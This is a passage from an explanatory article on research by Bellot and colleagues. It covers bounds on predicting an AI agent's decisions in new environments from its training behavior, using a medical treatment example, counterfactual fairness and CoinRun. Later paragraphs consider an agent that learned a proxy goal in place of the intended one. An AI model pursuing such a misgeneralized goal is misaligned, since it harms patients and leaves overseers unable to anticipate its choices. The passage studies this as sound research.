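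In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, 40 percent of patients had a certain blood pressure level. B worked for all of them and A for half. The AI will now treat patients who take a drug that gives everyone this level. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond to treatment at that level, so the AI may believe that B would work for anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of all patients, and A for 20 to 80 percent. B's expected advantage is therefore between −40 and +80 percentage points.

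Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the records but lead to opposite decisions. In one, treatment B works for 80 percent of patients and treatment A for 20 percent, while in the other, B works for 40 percent and A for 80 percent. Even someone who knows exactly what the AI wants can't predict which treatment it will choose.

We can make the prediction if the new situation was common enough in training. Suppose the treatments work as well as before for patients with this blood pressure, but a share *s* of the training patients had it. B then works for at least a share *s* of all training patients, and A for at most *s*/2 + (1 − *s*). If *s* exceeds two-thirds, B must be better overall, and we can rule out A.

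Data from more environments can narrow the range further, but uncertainty about the agent widens it. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, B's advantage in the original example could be anywhere from about −55 to +88 points. Bellot and colleagues also prove that no past behavior can rule out either treatment if observers know that something about blood pressure will change but not how.

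An observer can learn even less from behavior about whether an agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair. If a decision gives members of one group an average utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed that average by anything from −0.6 to +0.4. The range always includes zero, so the observer cannot conclude from behavior alone that the agent regards its decision as unfair.

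All of these bounds assume that the agent wants what the observers measure. Bellot and colleagues find that if it has learned a proxy instead, and we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended measure, its past behavior places no limits on its decisions in a new environment. They then assume that at least 90 percent of patients who are healthy by the intended measure are also healthy by the proxy. In the original example, this puts B's advantage between −64 and +82 points.

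That assumption could never rule out a treatment, however common the new situation was in training, because it allows the proxy to count every sick patient as healthy. We could also assume that the proxy makes this mistake at most 10 percent of the time. If 90 percent of training patients had the relevant blood pressure, B would then achieve the proxy goal for at least 81 percent of patients and A for at most 59.5 percent. We could therefore rule out A without knowing the AI's exact goal.

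In CoinRun, even perfect agreement in training wouldn't be enough. No training level had the coin away from the wall, so *s* is 0, and the difference in value between any two actions could be anywhere from −1 to +1.
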